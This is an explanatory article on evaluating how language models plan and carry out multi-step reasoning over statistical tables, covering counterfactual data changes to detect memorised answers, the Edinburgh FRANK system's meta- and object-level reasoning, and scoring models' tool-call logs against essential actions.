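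The other defence is to write new questions on unfamiliar documents, as Databricks did for OfficeQA Pro V2. But a lower score on V2 doesn't show that a model had seen the old answers, because the new questions also require more documents.

### Changing a value

A tester can detect both remembered figures and looked-up answers by changing a figure in the table so that the correct answer changes, then asking the question again. If Arvia has 200,000 pupils instead of 600,000, the region's total falls to 600,000. Belmar then has the most pupils, with 300,000, or 50% of the total.

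A model that still says "Arvia, 60%" didn't use the table. Other wrong answers are also informative:

| Answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Belmar, 50% | The model read the table and calculated from it |
| Arvia, 60% | It gave the old answer from memory or from a leaked key |
| Arvia, 33% | It read the new figures but assumed that Arvia was still the largest |
| Belmar, 30% | It found the new leader but divided by the old total of 1,000,000 |

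The last answer could also be the evaluator's fault. If the table has a row for the region's total and the evaluator didn't update it, a model that used that total would get 30%.

Some changes to the data test a model's reasoning better than others. Swapping Arvia's figure with Belmar's makes the answer "Belmar, 60%", which a model could get by reading the ranking and remembering the share. In the V2 question about Medicare spending, the 1992 figure cancels out of the slope, so altering it would not change the answer and could not show whether the model had calculated it. Refilling templates, as Qiu and colleagues did, changes many answers at once but leaves the underlying values as published.

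The share of altered questions that receive the old answer is a more useful sign of recall than accuracy on those questions. Accuracy can also fall because a model misreads a cell, but a misreading of the new table is unlikely to produce the old answer, "Arvia, 60%". A model that gives the new answer, "Belmar, 50%", has shown that it can work from the table, but it may still have answered the original question from memory, since the original table matched what it remembered.

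### When the model has reason to doubt the table

There is a good objection to using this test with real countries. Suppose a table gives India fewer secondary pupils than Nepal. A well-informed person would suspect a misprint, and a response that points this out is arguably more useful than one that gives Nepal as the answer without comment. The altered figure may also contradict a figure that the evaluator left unchanged, such as an enrolment rate, and noticing this takes more reasoning than picking the largest number. A better model could therefore score lower, because the test measures whether a model relies on the table rather than on what it learned in training, as well as whether it can follow the steps.

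An instruction to answer only from the table removes some of the ambiguity. If the model still answers from memory, it has failed to follow the instruction, which is a fault but not a failure to plan or calculate.

A cleaner solution is to invent the entities. Nobody has published figures for an invented entity such as Arvia, so a model can't recall them or find them through a web search, and the table can't conflict with anything it remembers. WikiHop uses an early version of this idea, replacing the candidate answers with placeholders. MMQA also includes a few invented facts, such as a golfer born in the wrong state, but the golfer's name is real, so the invented fact can conflict with what the model remembers.

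A model tested on invented data can't use its knowledge of which countries belong to a region or how large an enrolment figure should be, knowledge that analysts use to catch errors. A small table is easy to invent, but inventing something like the Treasury Bulletin would mean keeping thousands of pages of debts, revisions and footnotes consistent with one another, and a careless job would introduce contradictions that the real documents don't have. For archives of that kind, evaluators can probably do no more than change a few real figures and every total that depends on them.

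*Cofca* (2024) combines counterfactual text with a check on individual steps. For each multi-hop question about a passage, a language model also writes the sub-questions and their answers, so an evaluator can score the steps as well as the result. In the altered table, the sub-questions would ask which country has the most pupils, how many it has, and what the region's total is. A model that answers "Belmar, 50%" but gives the total as 1,000,000 can't have divided by the total it reports. However, a model may handle a sub-question differently on its own than within the chain, so the separate answers show which steps it can do but not which ones it took.

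## Judging a model's plan by its tool calls

A log of a model's tool calls is better evidence of which steps it took than its answers to separate sub-questions are. Suppose a model can get World Bank figures only by calling a function once for each figure. If it answers "Arvia" from memory or by guessing, the log won't contain the lookups. Ferguson, Bundy and Nuamah, of the University of Edinburgh, used such logs to judge how models plan as well as whether they answer correctly.

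They distinguish two levels of reasoning. Meta-level reasoning means choosing the steps. For the Arvia question, this means deciding to list the region's countries, get a figure for each, take the maximum, add up the figures and divide. Object-level reasoning means carrying out the steps, such as fetching Belmar's 300,000 or calculating that 600,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.6. Sinha and colleagues make much the same distinction between planning and execution, but the Edinburgh terms are decades older and come from programs designed to keep the two levels separate.

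### Programs with a separate planner

The terms belong to automated reasoning, the branch of computer science that builds programs to draw conclusions by logical rules. *Solving Mechanics Problems Using Meta-Level Inference* (Bundy, Byrd and colleagues, 1979) describes MECHO, a program that solved mechanics problems written in English. In one problem, a light string over a smooth pulley connects two particles of masses b and c, and the task is to find the acceleration a of the first particle.

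MECHO starts from the unknown quantity, finds the formulas that contain an acceleration, and chooses to resolve the forces on the first particle. The resulting equation contains a second unknown, the tension T in the string, so MECHO looks for another equation and chooses the second particle. With g for gravity, the two equations are

bg − T = ba

T − cg = ca,

and adding them gives a = g(b − c)/(b + c). Choosing the equations is the meta-level part, and MECHO does it without knowing the value of T. The object-level part applies general facts about mechanics, such as that two points moving at a constant relative velocity have no relative acceleration.

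FRANK, a later Edinburgh program, applies the same idea to statistics. *Automated Reasoning in the Age of the Internet* (Bundy, Nuamah and Lucas, 2018) explains how it answers the question "Which African country will have the largest population in 2021?" FRANK always tries to look the answer up first. When that fails, it splits Africa into countries and tries to look up each one's population. When that fails too, because 2021 is still in the future, it collects each country's census figures from 1901 to 2011, fits a curve to them and extends the curve to 2021. It then passes the estimates back up and takes the maximum.

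Each question becomes a tree whose leaves are lookups. If a node's children return v₁ to vₘ, the node returns h(v₁, …, vₘ), where h is an operation such as a sum, a maximum or a regression. In *Explainable Inference in the FRANK Query Answering System*, Nuamah and Bundy (2020) used these trees to generate explanations in English. For a question about which African country had the lowest population in 2010, FRANK generated the explanation that it had found the countries in Africa and calculated the minimum population, which gave Seychelles. Its sources didn't list the territory of Saint Helena, Ascension and Tristan da Cunha as a country, so the answer depended on the apparently routine step of listing the countries.

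Anyone can inspect FRANK's plan because the program builds it as a separate object. However, people have to write the rules it uses to split up questions. A language model doesn't need such rules, but it has no separate planner to inspect.

### Asking people whether a plan looks sensible

The group's first attempt to study planning in language models relied on human judgement. In *Evaluating the Meta- and Object-Level Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Ferguson, Guillou and colleagues (2025) wrote FRANKLIN, a set of 400 questions in the style of FRANK. They gave four small models without tools a sample of 64 of these questions, along with questions from three existing benchmarks. In one study the models just answered, and in the other they wrote a plan and then tried to carry it out. For each study, 256 people recruited online rated the responses.

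Raters judged between 83% and 95% of the plans for the FRANKLIN questions to be rational, depending on the model. When prompted to answer directly, the models made no attempt at an answer in 53% to 88% of responses. Writing a plan first reduced this to between 5% and 33% for three of the models, but GPT-4o-mini then gave no answer to any of the 64 questions. The researchers concluded that the models could imitate meta-level reasoning well but struggled at the object level.

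The second half of that conclusion is weak because the models had no access to data. A model that declines to state Togo's exact population from memory may be right to do so, and some of the models that did answer invented their figures. One gave a 2017 population for Hawaii "according to the World Bank", which has no such figure. The models also made arithmetic errors, such as calculating 12,600,000 × (1 − 0.002) as 12,492,000 instead of 12,574,800.

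A plan can look rational and still fail, for example if it uses the secondary enrolment rate when the answer depends on the number of pupils. Ferguson, Guillou and colleagues asked raters whether a plan was clear and sensible, but none of their questions required raters to check the plan against the data.

### Twenty templates and 22 tools

The group's later study supplies the data and compares tool calls instead of using raters. Ferguson and colleagues wrote 20 question templates with slots for 248 countries and territories, 22 regions, 94 World Bank indicators and 20 years. One asks for a country's share of a region's total, as in the Arvia example. Others ask for a country's rank in its region, its average yearly change between two years, or which of two regions had the higher average. At least four templates have yes-or-no answers, so a coin toss would earn at least 10 points of overall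 accuracy. Scoring the tool calls as well has an advantage here, because a coin toss wouldn't produce the right ones.

GPT-4.1 rewrote the indicators' official names as more natural phrases, such as "Secondary school enrolment rate" for "School enrolment, secondary (% gross)". The researchers say they removed indicators that report percentages of something else, such as farmland as a share of land area, but the enrolment rate is also a percentage. If it stayed in the pool, a template that asks for a regional total could have produced a question that requires a meaningless sum of percentages.

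The 22 tools are simple functions. Seven retrieve data. They search for indicators by keyword, convert names of indicators and countries to codes and back, list the countries in a region, and return one value for one country and year. Another 13 do arithmetic or comparisons, such as add, divide, mean, maximum and rank. The last two let the model write down a thought and submit its final answer.

The model reads the question and requests one or more tool calls. A program runs them and returns the results, and the model continues until it submits an answer. It can request several independent lookups at once, but it can't put one call inside another, so to add up twenty populations it has to copy all twenty numbers from the results into the add call. Ferguson and colleagues chose this design over having the model write code or SQL because they wanted it to reason about intermediate results.

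### Essential actions

For each template, the researchers wrote a sequence of tool calls that leads to the answer. A program fills in the slots, runs the calls, and records both the answer and the calls, which they name "essential actions". In the Arvia question there are nine:

| Purpose | Essential calls |
|---|---|
| Search for the indicator | 1 |
| Get its code | 1 |
| List the region's countries | 1 |
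| Retrieve the pupils in Arvia, Belmar and Corlan | 3 |
| Take the maximum | 1 |
| Add up the three values | 1 |
| Divide 600,000 by 1,000,000 | 1 |

The scoring program compares the model's calls with this set, ignoring notes and the final answer. A call counts as a hit if it matches an essential one in both the tool and the values it uses. A search counts if it returns the right indicator, whatever the keywords, and "less than" counts the same as "greater than" with the values swapped. If the model repeats a call, only one instance counts. Then

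precision = hits / calls the model made

recall = hits / essential calls.

Suppose a model guesses an indicator name that doesn't exist and gets an error message. It then searches properly, gets the code, lists the countries and retrieves the three values, but retrieves Belmar's twice. It finds the maximum with a tool, adds the figures without one, and divides with a tool. Eight of its ten calls are hits, so its precision is 0.80. Its recall is 8/9, or 0.89, because it never called the add tool. Its answer, "Arvia, 60%", is correct.

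### Results on 400 questions

Ferguson and colleagues tested eight models on 20 questions from each template. The table gives the results without worked examples. The last column is the share of questions on which at least one tool call returned an error.

| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Questions with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.05 |
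| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| Qwen 3 30B-A3B | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.34 |

Size was a poor guide to performance. Llama 3.3 did worst by far, although it has more than twice as many parameters as any of the Qwen models. The researchers suggest that Qwen 3's training in extended reasoning explains the gap, but they didn't test this by switching the reasoning off.

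Adding one or three examples of each tool's input and output changed little, though Llama 3.3 fell from 0.39 to 0.28 with three examples. Qwen 3 32B scored between 0.84 and 0.86 in all three settings. The examples used random arguments and showed only how each tool works, so they couldn't help a model decide which tools a question needs. But in the test on Swiss statistics, GPT-3.5 improved greatly when it saw similar questions with their finished queries. The tool examples reduced errors for several models, but for Qwen 3 14B the share of questions with an error rose from 19% to 44%.

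The models varied in how well they recovered from errors. For five of the eight, accuracy was about the same or higher on questions where a tool had returned an error. The researchers think these models used the error messages productively, but the two groups of questions may differ in difficulty. Some errors were also almost harmless, such as when a model guessed an indicator's name before searching for it. A fairer test would make tools fail at random on otherwise identical questions.

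Many failures triggered no error message from a tool. Llama 3.3 answered 61% of the questions incorrectly but received an error on only 34%, so at least 27% of its runs ended in a wrong answer with no error. For Mistral Small, the minimum is 18%. This would happen if a model used a valid code for the wrong series.

In a separate test, the models had to calculate in writing, without the arithmetic tools. Qwen 3 32B lost about 10 percentage points. The instructions also forbade rounding, so an average over a dozen countries had to keep all its digits. Ferguson and colleagues conclude that language models remain severely limited at basic mathematics. All eight models are small or mid-sized and date from 2024 and 2025, and the conclusion does not apply to the frontier models of late 2026. Even the older models could already avoid written arithmetic by running code on clean tables.

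### What a missing call means

The researchers infer strong meta-level reasoning from high accuracy, precision and recall, which is reasonable when all three are close to 1. Lower values are much harder to interpret, because quite different behaviour can produce the same score and the effect of a mistake depends on the size of the region. The table gives precision and recall for four ways of answering the question about the largest country and its share.

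| What the model does | 3 countries: precision | 3 countries: recall | 20 countries: precision | 20 countries: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes exactly the essential calls | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Adds the values two at a time | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Does all the arithmetic in its head | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Uses the wrong series throughout | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

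With three countries, a model that correctly adds 600,000 and 300,000 and then adds 100,000 to the result gets the same precision and recall as the careless model that guessed a name, repeated a lookup and skipped the add tool. Similarly, if the essential call for an average is "mean", a model that adds the three values and divides by 3 makes eight calls with six hits, for a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.86.

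Ferguson and colleagues accept this penalty as a sign that the model didn't pick the best tool. They also argue that, apart from such small variations, the questions have no competing valid approaches. That is partly because they removed indicators that a model could obtain in two ways, such as the share of a country's land used for farming, which is published as a percentage but can also be calculated from two areas.

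Lookups account for most of the score when the region is large. With 20 countries there are 26 essential calls, and 23 of them fetch data, including 20 that retrieve the same indicator for one country after another. Only the other three, which do the arithmetic, reflect how the model planned to use the figures. A model that makes every data call but does the arithmetic without tools still has a recall of 0.88, whether its answer is right or wrong. Reporting recall separately for data and arithmetic would show this, since the model would score 23 out of 23 on data and 0 out of 3 on arithmetic.

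The model that uses the wrong series has the opposite problem. It searches, lists the countries, retrieves a figure for each, takes the maximum, adds and divides, all in the right order. But because its indicator code is wrong, every later call contains the wrong values. Only the search and the list of countries count as hits, so one mistake makes it miss seven of the nine calls, or 24 of 26 in the larger region. Ferguson and colleagues attribute Llama 3.3's low scores to invented indicator codes that spoiled the lookups after them. The spread of its results fits this explanation. Its precision averaged 0.33 with a standard deviation of 0.39, close to the maximum of 0.47 possible for that average, so it must have matched nearly all the calls on some questions and almost none on others. Its low recall is therefore poor evidence that it couldn't plan the right steps.

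The measure was meant to isolate meta-level reasoning, but some object-level mistakes also lower the score. If the careless model had done the addition without calling a tool and got 1,100,000, its division would also have contained a wrong value. Its precision would have fallen to 0.70 and its recall to 0.78, even though it chose the same steps.

Higher recall also did not always mean higher accuracy. Mistral Small made more of the essential calls than Qwen 3 32B, 88% against 81%, but answered fewer questions correctly. Qwen evidently did some steps correctly without tools. The researchers count this as a meta-level failure because they instructed the models to use a tool whenever one is available. In that respect, recall measures how well a model follows the prompt as much as how well it plans.

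The prompt also helps with planning. It instructs the model to break the question into smaller tasks, to "create a step-by-step plan", and to use the result of each step in the next one. The list of tools gives further hints. A tool for listing a region's countries next to one called "maximum" suggests comparing the countries one by one, which was the main thing FRANK's designers had to program. These hints don't fully explain the models' performance, since all eight models received them and their recall still ranged from 0.28 to 0.88. The researchers could measure how much the hints contribute by removing the planning instructions, or by replacing the 22 tools with a single one that runs code.

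The main advantage of the logs is still that they rule out answers given purely from memory. The models always tried to retrieve the figures with a tool, and Ferguson and colleagues saw no invented data values, in contrast to the made-up population of Hawaii in the earlier study. But a model could fetch all three figures and then give a share it remembered. A tester could easily check this by changing a value in the local data files.

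### When a lookup finds nothing

All 400 questions have complete data. Ferguson and colleagues also generated unanswerable questions with gaps in their data, but report no results for them. They do not study questions that can still be answered when some figures are missing, or how models change their plans, and leave both for later work.

A test without missing data leaves out the situation in which meta-level reasoning matters most. FRANK's search for the African population figures consists largely of responses to failed lookups. A model can follow its first plan to the end if every lookup succeeds, but if Corlan's figure is missing, it has to decide whether to leave Corlan out, use the previous year's figure or decline to answer. A fixed list of essential actions can't be used to score that decision unless the list's author has decided beforehand which responses are acceptable.

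The requirement for complete data also favours small regions. If each figure is available 95% of the time, independently of the others, a three-country region has complete data 86% of the time (0.95³) and a twenty-country region only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). Real gaps tend to cluster in certain countries and indicators, so the actual percentages will differ. Still, questions about large or poorly documented regions are less likely to meet the requirement.

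### Scoring the connections between calls

Other researchers have since proposed scores that address some of these problems, mostly for tool use in general. *AuditKIT* (2026), an evaluation toolkit, lets the reference list several valid routes, so an evaluator could accept both "mean" and "add, then divide", but would have to write down every acceptable route in advance.

The toolkit also scores how a model groups its calls into turns. If a model looks up Arvia, Belmar and Corlan one at a time instead of in parallel, its ordinary precision and recall stay the same, but a separate score for parallel calls falls. Another score falls if the model requests dependent calls together, before their inputs exist, for instance if it asks for the region's total and divides by that total in the same turn. This mistake is more serious than making the lookups one at a time, which is only slower, because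 the model must have got the total from somewhere other than the tool.

*ToolLIFT* (2026) describes a more direct measure of the plan. It scores the choice of tools separately from the links between calls, where a link means that one call uses another's output. In the Arvia question, the indicator code should come from the code lookup, and the total in the division should come from the sum. A model that picks the wrong series but passes its code and figures along correctly would keep nearly all of these links, but its recall on essential actions would be 0.22. Links seem better than recall for judging meta-level reasoning, as long as a separate score covers the choice of series.

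Methods also disagree about whether the order of calls matters. Essential actions form a set, so a model can add before taking the maximum or after. *ARCHER* (2026), a study of small language models, also requires a call to match the reference in its position. Applied to the Arvia question, that rule would penalize a harmless change of order. The same study also checks whether the result recorded after each calculation matches what a calculator would return. This check matters when a model writes both the call and its result, because the model could write a false result. In the World Bank test a program supplies the results, so this problem can't arise.

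Extra calls can also matter more when they change data than when they only read it. *Multi-Step Tool-Calling over Korean Open Public APIs* (2026) gives the example of a task whose reference solution adds 20 units to a tank. A model that adds 20 and then another 10 has made the required call but left the tank in the wrong state. The benchmark therefore compares the final state with the expected one and scores duplicate calls separately, as inefficiency. Looking up Belmar's pupils twice doesn't change the World Bank files, so low precision there mainly indicates wasted effort.

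### Grading written steps

When a model writes out its reasoning instead of calling tools, there are no calls to match, so someone has to read the steps. *A Survey of Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) mentions a test in which models reached correct answers through wrong steps.

A second model can grade the written reasoning. *V-tableR1*, a method for training models to answer questions about images of tables, uses GPT-5 to score reasoning from 1 to 5. On 1,000 questions, *V-tableR1* (2026) reports that the small model it started from scored 4.0 for logic, 2.8 for the accuracy of its intermediate steps, and 2.3 for locating the right cells. Its reasoning was much more coherent than it was accurate about the table, and human raters found the same pattern in the tool-free study of plans. After training, the accuracy score rose to 3.4 and the cell-location score to 3.8. These grades depend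 on how well GPT-5 notices mistakes, and the survey cites evidence that many general-purpose models are poor at finding errors in a chain of steps.

People can check steps more reliably, but it takes a lot of labour. Pan and colleagues had two annotators check each reasoning trace in ReasonTabQA and a third settle disagreements. Every quoted figure had to be within 0.5% of the value in the table, so 602,000 pupils for Arvia would pass and 612,000 would fail. The steps also had to form a complete chain. The checks were meant to produce sound training examples, so they don't provide a score for the models' own reasoning.

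### Several turns and untidy tables

*How Far Can LLM Agents Reason with Tables?*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, extends the scoring of tool use to conversations. Its benchmark, TableAgent-Bench, has 1,310 dialogues in two languages, based on 2,275 industrial tables with complex layouts. The user's request changes during each dialogue. In the invented region, someone might first ask for the country with the most pupils, then for its number of teachers, and then for the same figures a year earlier. The model has to interpret "the same figures" as both the pupil and teacher series for Arvia.

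The scores cover whether the agent finds the right table, whether its tool calls make sense, and whether the whole run succeeds. This is useful because an essential-action score alone makes it hard to tell a wrong table from a bad plan. Of the 25 agents tested, the strongest used Gemini 3 Pro Preview and reached 53.4% information coverage. Comparing that figure with Qwen 3 32B's accuracy of 0.84 on World Bank questions can't show how much harder planning becomes over several turns, because the measures, tables, tools and number of turns all differ. Running the World Bank questions as dialogues, with the same data and tools, would come closer to showing this.

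Evaluators need to check any score they use against people's judgement of the same runs. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes such an audit for tool-use tests, in which experts read the record of each run and compare their verdict with the benchmark's. For the World Bank study, a few experts could read a hundred logs without seeing the scores and mark each plan as sound or unsound. If the experts marked the plans of models that added numbers two at a time as sound, but the program gave those models a precision of 0.57, the program would need changing.
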